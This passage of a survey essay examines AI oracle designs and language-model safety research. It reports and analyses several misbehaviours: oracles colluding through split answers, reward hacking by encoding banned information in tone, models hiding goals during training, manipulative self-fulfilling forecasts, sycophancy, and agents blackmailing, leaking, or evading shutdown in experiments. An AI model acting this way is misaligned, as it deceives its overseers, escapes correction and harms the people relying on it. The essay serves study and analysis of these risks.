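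People will want to combine short answers, which can make them unsafe. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who believe any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 2⁵ = 32 answers, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers. That takes 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first 5 and another for the last 5. Even if all 32 half-answers are safe, some of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations may not be. If the operators can't check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both oracles released, possibly without communicating.

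This danger disappears if the operators can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they consult the second. That solves the problem for questions that divide into parts people can check separately. A password that works only when complete doesn't divide in this way, and many designs probably don't either.

### Rewards settled before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a system whose operator can read long answers but cannot act on them until the episode's rewards are final. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining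 steps receive a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its outputs only to maximize the current episode's reward, so it would gain nothing from persuading the operator to do something outside.

Armstrong's bunker had to contain a machine that might be trying to escape. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, use the room mainly to control the order of events, so that any influence the machine has on the outside world comes too late to increase its reward.

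The same timing prevents the operator from waiting eighteen months for the result of a drug trial before rewarding BoMAI. BoMAI therefore earns its reward for convincing the operator, and a correct answer helps only as far as the operator can recognise one. Cohen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a system without outside ambitions gives people time to discover a bad answer, return with a better understanding, and ask for the strongest argument against the next proposal. Their argument is reasonable for a drug that doctors can stop prescribing, but less reassuring if the bad answer was the design of a more powerful AI.

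They also consider whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside. They reply that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This assumes the operator can tell which of his later actions would carry out the threat.

Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first is about ability. A human mentor chooses BoMAI's outputs in some episodes, but the probability of this falls towards zero as BoMAI learns, and in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The second is about safety and addresses a problem that the sealed room does not solve.

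BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. It could hypothesise that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second, BoMAI might gain reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. This also applies to the counterfactual oracle's diagrams.

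Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising hypotheses that need more memory during an episode. Predicting events in a sealed room should take less memory than predicting the room and the outside world together. If each extra memory cell halves a hypothesis's initial weight, needing 20 more cells cuts that weight to about a millionth. They prove that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on hypotheses that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe.

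The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, but it is only loosely related to the assumption. The proof also requires the true world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, so BoMAI has to consider so many that no real computer could run it. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the period before BoMAI settles on safe models. They argue that it would learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans outside.

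### Approval in place of outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a short-horizon reward on language models at Google DeepMind to try to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Their method covers hacks that take several steps, such as the attempt to acquire computers in the 100-question example.

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what the step leads to. An attempt to buy servers would therefore earn approval only if the overseer thought buying them was a good idea.

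Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system under this rule has an incentive to control the current situation and current rewards, but not later ones. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, well-made tests. The version trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The result held over ten training runs, though they had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer" at the start so that training had something to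 improve.

In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions got worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap didn't affect it.

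The third setting was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned a point, and the episode ended when the camera detected this. Systems that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both blocks. A system that planned only one step ahead, with good guidance from the approval score, pushed in only one, as intended. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval score, the system needed to plan further ahead to do the task at all.

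In one variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the actual result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, and the hidden signals about nationality came back. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks good in advance, because rewarding the step's results restores the incentive to manipulate whoever acts on it. A counterfactual oracle can safely be rewarded for results because nobody acts on the answers that earn the reward.

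MONA offers little protection within a single answer. An oracle that flatters the overseer in one reply is hacking its reward in one step, which Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent. MONA may also reduce performance, because the system won't learn excellent strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Their example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, but think much more capable ones may need something like it.

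### The goal that training produces

These arguments establish what a system would do if it maximised its reward, but a trained network may not do that. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Somebody designed a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Similarly, a network may do its job without having a goal, or it may have a goal that differs from what its training rewards.

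Their example is a system that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system may go to the furniture. Similarly, the drug company's oracle could learn to predict either the result of a trial or whatever result the company's database will record. The two predictions match until the oracle has a chance to influence the database.

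BoMAI largely avoids this problem because its programmers write the goal directly into the algorithm, which learns only its model of the world, but nobody can run that algorithm. Practical versions of the other designs would probably use trained networks, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their rule removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee what the network does.

A system could also keep a learned goal through training by hiding it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for reaching corner A but has the goal of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the robot only after the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training corrects it and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that understood this would behave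 perfectly until training ended.

An oracle has reason to hide a wrong goal during training only if the goal extends beyond the current round, the oracle knows what the training rewards, and it expects the training to stop mattering. Short-horizon rewards make the first condition less likely. Hubinger and colleagues think such far-reaching goals are most likely to arise when training requires planning across episodes, which an oracle rewarded one answer at a time does not have to do. If its goal is wrong but covers only the present answer, it has no reason to hide the goal, so testers are more likely to notice it. But they also say it is unclear how far-reaching goals arise, so short episodes may make them less likely without ruling them out.

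The counterfactual design is weak against an oracle that has somehow acquired the goal of getting out. With one erasure in 100, such an oracle could send e with a 99% chance that somebody would read it and that it would not be scored. The oracle's reward would give it no reason to send e, but it would be acting on its other goal instead. More frequent erasures would catch more of these attempts but leave the company with fewer answers.

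Hubinger and colleagues suggest withholding information about its training from the system, but this would be difficult for an oracle that needs to know a great deal about the world. They also suggest examining a network's internal workings and selecting against bad goals, though they judged this out of reach with the tools available in 2019. Bengio and colleagues later proposed consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the system's answers after release.

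## Answers that change what they predict, 2019 to 2026

The counterfactual oracle earns points only for answers that nobody reads. But most people who consult a forecaster want a forecast that stays accurate after they read it, so a company might score its oracle on published forecasts instead. This oracle's only goal is the accuracy of its current answer, and it would gain nothing from release or faster computers. It can still steer events toward outcomes that are easier to forecast, because its published forecasts affect what happens.

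Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, states that a model's predictions are performative whenever they concern people. That is a little too broad, since a forecast nobody sees changes nothing, but it covers most of what a company or a government would ask an oracle.

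### Forecasts that stay true

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, publishing a forecast of 6 raised a company's profit from 6 to 7.8, which is 0.7 times the original 6 plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast x that is still right after publication has to satisfy

x = (0.7 × 6) + 0.6x

so 0.4x = 4.2, and x = 10.5. If the oracle announces 10.5, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A number like this is a fixed point, a forecast that equals the outcome it leads to. It is the only one in this example. Announcing it also raises the company's profit by 75% compared with silence, although the oracle has done nothing except give an accurate answer.

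The oracle can approach 10.5 without anyone knowing the formula, by publishing each observed profit as its next forecast. If it publishes 6 and the profit is 7.8, it publishes 7.8 next time. The profit is then 8.88, and after that 9.53, with each round closing 40% of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues studied this kind of repeated retraining and proved that it settles at a fixed point if outcomes respond weakly enough to forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Without those conditions, it may never settle. If investors responded twice as strongly, so that the 0.6 became 1.2, the forecast would rise without limit.

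Economists had long argued about whether a forecast can stay accurate once it is published. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can defeat it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with theorems about fixed points. For a single probability, a graph can show the idea, with the announced probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal and the announcement is therefore correct.

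Sometimes no single forecast can be correct, because the chance of the event jumps as the forecast changes. For example, an event might have an 80% chance if the oracle announces 50% or less, and a 20% chance if it announces anything higher. Perdomo's solution is to let the oracle choose its forecast at random. If it announces 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half, the event happens half the time on average, which matches the forecasts. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that pass this sort of test, efficiently and from observed data, however abruptly people react. But readers hear "about 50%" every time, when the actual chance is 80% or 20%.

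Perdomo also proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this way and still have the largest error of any available option. He considers this a weakness of the old standard, since a forecaster could reduce its error by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. People worried about oracles would see that steering as the problem.

### The bank run

Suppose a bank's depositors read an oracle's forecast of whether the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50%, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw, and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are both fixed points, meaning that either would be accurate if the oracle gave it.

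Scoring by squared error doesn't treat them equally:

expected error of announcing 5% = (0.05 × 0.95²) + (0.95 × 0.05²) = 0.0475

expected error of announcing 99% = (0.99 × 0.01²) + (0.01 × 0.99²) = 0.0099

Forecasting 99% ruins the bank, but that forecast has about a fifth of the expected error of the alternative. An oracle that chooses its answer by the score each one would lead to will therefore announce 99%, and anyone who later checks its record will conclude that it is an excellent forecaster.

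The score rewards whichever forecast makes the outcome closer to certain, whether that outcome is good or bad for depositors. An honest forecast of p has an expected error of p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the panic raised the chance of failure only to 90%, a forecast of 90% would have an expected error of 0.09, and the oracle would score better with a forecast that kept depositors calm.

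Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) introduced many AI safety researchers to this worry. It argues that a forecasting system trained only to reduce its errors might come to favour self-fulfilling prophecies, even though nobody gave it any goal about the world.

The danger depends on how the oracle picks its answer. An oracle that compares answers by the score each would bring about is an agent with a very narrow goal. A system that is only fitted to records of past bank failures may also announce a 99% chance of failure and cause a run, but only by accident.

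### A better score for a false forecast

The oracle in the bank example is honest, but in general an oracle that maximises its score won't be. Proper scoring rules make honesty optimal only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues worked out what happens when the forecast can affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the oracle believes once it has made that forecast, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points.

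Suppose the drug company asks whether its new drug will become the best seller in its class. If the oracle announces 80%, the chance is 80%. Doctors pay some attention to the forecast, so every 10 points added to the announcement raise the true chance by 2 points. Announcing 90% makes the chance 82%:

expected error of announcing 80% = (0.80 × 0.2²) + (0.20 × 0.8²) = 0.160

expected error of announcing 90% = (0.82 × 0.1²) + (0.18 × 0.9²) = 0.154

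The exaggeration scores better, and in this example 90% is the best possible announcement. The penalty for being wrong grows with the square of the gap between the announcement and the honest answer, so it is close to zero for a small exaggeration. The benefit of making the outcome more certain grows in proportion to the exaggeration, so it exceeds the penalty when the exaggeration is small.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if people's reactions to a forecast are smooth and in a certain sense random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at the very edge of the range. The bank example was an exception because depositors reacted in exactly the same way to forecasts of 4%, 5% and 6%, so a slightly dishonest forecast would not have scored better.

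They also limit how large the lie can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the announced probability differs from the true one by at most the strength of the oracle's influence times the announcement's distance from 50%. For the drug, that limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the gap between the announced 90% and the true 82%.

Their version of a bank run has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under their formula, an oracle scored by squared error announces a 100% chance of a run, which makes the true chance 94.6%. The announcement overstates the chance of a run and also raises it.

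When a question has only two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designers want, provided they know a limit on the oracle's influence. But such a rule penalizes equal mistakes very unequally. Suppose each extra percentage point in the forecast can shift the true probability by a full point, and the designers want the two to agree to within about one point. The rule in the proof must then penalize a small mistake near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. A system trained this way might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that any rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance.

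With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the problem, and the remaining error is at least proportional to the oracle's influence when that influence is small. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the announced and true probabilities was 0.10. The cases were artificial, so this average is weak evidence of how inaccurate a real oracle would be. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, but constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where users can audit forecasts.

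An oracle that reported only fixed points could still choose among them. Under the repaired rule for two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. The designers could set up the rule so that the bank's oracle prefers the low forecast of failure, which would probably be better for depositors. But that would give the oracle a preference about whether banks fail, and somebody would have to choose the right preference for every question.

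Oesterheld and colleagues think changing the learning procedure is more promising. The system repeatedly adjusts its forecast to fit the outcomes that followed its last one, as if the forecast could not affect them. This is the retraining that led from 6 to 10.5. When the forecast settles, it is honest, but the starting point determines which honest forecast the system reaches. In the bank example, an oracle that begins by announcing 20% ends at 5%, and one that begins at 60% ends at 99%.

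The second bank still fails, but no longer because its failure improved anyone's score. Retraining can also lock in a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears that she is likely to do badly in an exam, stops studying and does badly. Her result matches the forecast, so retraining on it gives the system no reason to change the forecast.

### When learners exploited their influence

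Whether a trained system exploits its influence therefore depends partly on how it learns. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with tasks simple enough that a learner able to notice the incentive would almost certainly act on it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes.

In the first task, the learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. A learner could therefore make the next round easier by accepting a little over 0.25 of extra squared error in the current one. Learners trained after each round to reduce that round's error almost never did this.

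Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a standard way to tune learning systems. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies from the best-scoring 20%. Large populations often learned to make the bad prediction, although the measure of error had not changed. This happened because learners that happened to make their own future easier scored well later, and the program copied them.

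The second task was a game in which each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating immediately reduced a learner's score by half a point and added one point in the next round. The researchers set the discount rate to zero, so each learner should have considered only its immediate reward and never cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation, even when copying happened after every round.

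Q-learning, a much simpler method that estimates how much reward each action tends to bring, also failed sometimes, even without copying. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it mostly encountered cooperation after cooperation, which gave a reward of 0, and refusal after refusal, which gave a reward of −½. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as refusal, and in three runs out of five the learner went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. This is a difficulty for designs that rely on short-horizon rewards, because training a learner only on immediate reward doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if it ignored the future.

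The remedy tested, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the task after every round, so a learner that makes the next round easier helps whichever learner arrives next. In both simple tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its ordinary level, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of a news site, where showing readers an article increased their interest in the topic and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also shifted faster, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't make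 use of the incentive. The researchers built the site so that recommendations would change its readers, so the simulation shows what training can do with such an effect, but not how strong the effect is on real news sites.

A company could unintentionally recreate the copying step if it ran twenty versions of its oracle at twenty banks and kept the versions with the smallest errors. The versions that predicted failure would have an average error of 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for the rest, so the company would keep them even if none had taken the effect of a forecast into account. Moving the versions between banks wouldn't help, because each forecast affects the bank it describes, and so reduces its own error, before the version moves.

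### Answering with a set

In a 2026 preprint, Heitzig proposes to take away the oracle's choice among fixed points but leave its influence alone. He states that an AI assistant, Claude Opus 5, helped produce the text and that he takes full responsibility for it.

In Heitzig's scheme, the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of one number. A person who hears "5% to 30%" might act on 5%, or on the upper half of the range. Whichever part the person acts on, the resulting probability must be in the set. Each value in the set must also result from acting on some part of it, so the oracle can't widen its answer with other values. If several sets meet both requirements, the oracle must report the smallest.

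Such a smallest set always exists. A set is self-contained if it includes every probability that can result from reading some part of it. At least one self-contained set exists, the full range from 0% to 100%. The values common to all self-contained sets also form a self-contained set, which is the smallest. If it included a value that no reading could produce, deleting that value would leave a still smaller self-contained set, which is impossible. This is a case of the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which Heitzig applies correctly.

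For the bank, the calculation starts with the chance of failure if the oracle declined to answer. Suppose depositors are nervous and this chance is 30%. Heitzig treats silence as one way of reading any answer, so the answer must include 30%. Announcing 30% would calm the depositors and reduce the chance to 5%, so the answer must also include 5%. Announcing 5% would lead to 5% again. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, and a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause, the answer is "5% to 30%" and the oracle cannot choose 99% instead.

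That solves the narrow problem, but the rule, like the squared error, doesn't take the depositors into account. If the bank has a 60% chance of failing when the oracle says nothing, and announcing 60% raises that chance to 99%, the smallest range is "60% to 99%". The oracle has to publish that range, and the bank will almost certainly fail.

Heitzig's own sets are also in some tension with his objection to counterfactual oracles, because they always include the probability for a world in which nobody has read the answer. After the oracle announces "5% to 30%", the chance of failure is 5%, and the 30% applies only to people who ignore the announcement. One can defend including the 30% by pointing out that some people will ignore the announcement.

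Heitzig's main example is a start-up company whose chance of success has fixed points at 10%, 80% and 90%. If the oracle gave no answer, the chance would be 40%. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%, so it excludes the fixed points at 80% and 90%. A second version of his rule includes every fixed point, but its answer, "10% to 90%", gives the founder little information. People have to decide which version to use before the oracle answers, so they make some of the choice themselves. Heitzig suggests his rule for the Scientist AI programme, which leaves any choice among fixed points to separate code that follows written criteria.

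The harder practical problem is that the calculation requires knowing how people would react to every answer the oracle might give. Heitzig takes these reactions as given in the mathematics. In practice, he would train one network to predict them, grade it only on accuracy, and use an ordinary search program to find the set. But the oracle publishes only one answer to each question, so nobody sees how people would have reacted to the others. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Mistakes about those unseen reactions would change the published set. A company that kept whichever network had the smallest errors on published answers would again be selecting for predictable outcomes, much as population-based training did.

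## Language models as answering machines, 2020 to 2026

The first general question-answerers that large numbers of people used were language models, programs that learn from a huge collection of text to predict how a piece of text continues. None of the scoring schemes described above shaped them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could answer questions on almost any subject, although nobody had programmed it with the goal of answering them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week.

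Developers first trained language models to predict text, then to give answers people liked, and later to complete tasks with tools. Each stage can give a model a preference about results, but in a different way.

### Predicting the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a document. The training program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token.

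Suppose "worked" follows the words "In the trial, the drug" in 70% of documents, and "failed" follows them in the other 30%. Then:

expected penalty for saying 70% = −(0.7 × ln 0.7) − (0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

expected penalty for saying 90% = −(0.7 × ln 0.9) − (0.3 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.76

This is a proper scoring rule, and the predictions can't affect documents that people have already written. Pre-training therefore happens to satisfy the condition that the counterfactual oracle needs erasures to secure. (The condition weakens as text written by AI spreads on the internet and ends up in later training data.)

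But the 70% describes documents, not drugs. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, illustrate the difference with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, an accurate forecast of the camera's picture will still show a diamond. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and then training data. If drug companies publish their successful trials but not their failed ones, a perfect predictor of that text will be too optimistic about drugs.

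Even so, Hubinger and colleagues thought that careful use of predictors was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. A pure predictor makes each output the best prediction available at that point, and doesn't choose early words to make later ones easier to predict. It would have no reason to fill the world with computers to predict better. They also expected training to instil a simple aim like prediction more reliably than a complicated one. They acknowledged that little was known about what training had produced, and listed possibilities ranging from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

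Their argument has an important exception. A predictor predicting an agent will output whatever that agent would write. They therefore advise people to ask for text that a human would produce, and call it highly unsafe to ask a model to predict itself or another AI. Ordinary chat comes close to doing that, because the software can give the model a conversation in which the next speaker is an AI and have the model write that speaker's reply.

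Hubinger and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. GPT-3.5 wrote that, unfortunately, there is no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, naming a research group that works on alignment, it wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to contain a full solution. The new title changed the kind of document the model predicted, but didn't ensure that the document would contain a real solution.

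With a much stronger predictor, the same request could be dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to people publishing a real solution this year and a four-in-a-million chance to a hostile AI publishing a convincing fake. A document that looks like a solution is then four times as likely to be the fake as the real one, so the best prediction is usually the hostile AI's text. Hubinger and colleagues raise this worry, but they also note that the model might instead infer a world in which human research is further ahead, which would make the request less dangerous.

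Asking for a document from 2050 would make a real solution more plausible, but by then powerful AI systems might be writing much of the text. It was also unclear whether models of the time could predict future documents at all. An earlier version of the same model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It also accepted an article about snow in New York in July, so its judgments of dates supported only rough conclusions.

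Imitation is therefore the first way a language model could acquire a preference about results. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) again name it as a source of drives such as self-preservation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, such a drive might belong only to the character the model is predicting, but that would do little to protect a user who acts on the character's advice.

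### Training for approval

A model that only continues text is an awkward oracle. It may respond to a question about a drug with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers fixed this by training the model first on examples of good answers and then on people's judgments of answers. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

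Bengio and colleagues point out that this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. It doesn't follow that the model plans those effects. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor, and the best system under that rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a manager tells the model he is sure the blood-pressure drug will work. The original predictor would give the honest answer, 70%, with a probability of 0.6, and an inflated 90% with a probability of 0.4. If judges like the inflated answer better by one point and β is 0.5, its probability becomes

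(0.4 × e²) / (0.4 × e² + 0.6) ≈ 0.83

The system now flatters the manager five times out of six, but the calculation doesn't require it to predict how he will react. It is still the old predictor, with its probabilities shifted towards answers people have liked. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think many models trained on feedback may still count as predictors, though they are unsure. A different network could get the same reward by working out what the judge wants to hear. The drug company couldn't tell from the answers alone which kind of system it had bought.

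Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that training on human feedback made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. The following year, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They checked whether an assistant judged a text more kindly when told that the user had written it, and whether it abandoned a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" All five assistants showed sycophancy. The researchers also found that people and reward models, whose judgments are used in training, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one.

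Newer models were still sycophantic in 2025. SycEval, a Stanford test using mathematical and medical questions, found sycophancy in 58% of cases across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models. That figure includes cases where a user's pressure moved the model towards the right answer, so it isn't an error rate. BrokenMath is a better guide to error because it tests models on plausible but false mathematical claims. The best model it tested was sycophantic 29% of the time.

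In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users reported that it praised dangerous decisions and endorsed delusions. OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. Anthropic later claimed that sycophancy fell by 70% to 85% on its own measures from one model to the next, so developers can apparently reduce it substantially.

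The models in these tests only answered questions. Armstrong's warning that approval would give an oracle practice in manipulating people has come true, at least in a mild form. Resetting the system after each answer does not help, because a flattering reply earns approval within a single answer. The tests do not show whether a sycophantic model has any aim beyond the reply it is giving.

### How far text alone can move people

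Yudkowsky's role-plays suggested that an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to let it out of the box using only text, but five sessions couldn't show how persuasive a machine would be. Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI persuasion on political opinions and charitable giving in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They instructed the AI to persuade and gave it no tools, so it could act only through text.

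In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

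Next, 43 of the debaters trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, and it lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when its replies were shortened to about 50 words and slowed to a minute and a half.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

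In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Its effect on a new decision to donate had disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring for politics, but a gatekeeper has to let an AI out only once, so an immediate donation is the closer comparison.

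The results for the slowed AI give some support to limiting an oracle's bandwidth, but short replies only reduced its persuasiveness to that of a very good debater, and it still changed people's minds. The participants were also strangers in a paid survey with no reason to resist, whereas a gatekeeper would know that persuasion was the danger. Like Yudkowsky's sessions, the study's results concern only what an oracle could do if it had a reason to persuade people, because the researchers gave the AI that goal.

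### Adding tools and a task

Developers turn an assistant into an agent by putting it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next command. The loop can be a very simple program, much like the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

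Developers can then train the model on finished tasks. If a coding job takes 200 commands and the program passes its tests at the end, the reward makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led there. The model can therefore learn to choose early commands that make later ones more successful, which Hubinger and colleagues' pure predictor doesn't do. Of the three routes, this is the most direct way for a model to acquire a preference about results.

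*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models as plain chatbots with models that can use tools. The rate of prohibited operations rose from 0% in the chatbots to as much as 85% in the agents. The 0% was inevitable, because a chatbot with no tools can't carry out operations. The more useful finding is that some agents wrote what read like a refusal while making the prohibited tool call. A company that tested its model only by reading its answers would have missed these calls.

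*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a general gap between how models judge a situation when asked and how they behave in it. In one of its examples, Lynch and colleagues gave models from several developers a harmless business goal, access to a fictional company's email and the ability to send messages. Models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in some cases. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports misaligned behaviour in 22% to 98% of cases across ten model variants that could choose among six tools. Eight of the variants had rates above 65%. Versions trained to reason at length were less often deceptive but more often did the wrong thing openly. These rates are for agents, so on their own they don't show how much the tools contributed.

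Shutdown is the case closest to the theory of instrumental goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and the tools to work through them. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models got around the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two of them but left it at 72% in the third, xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

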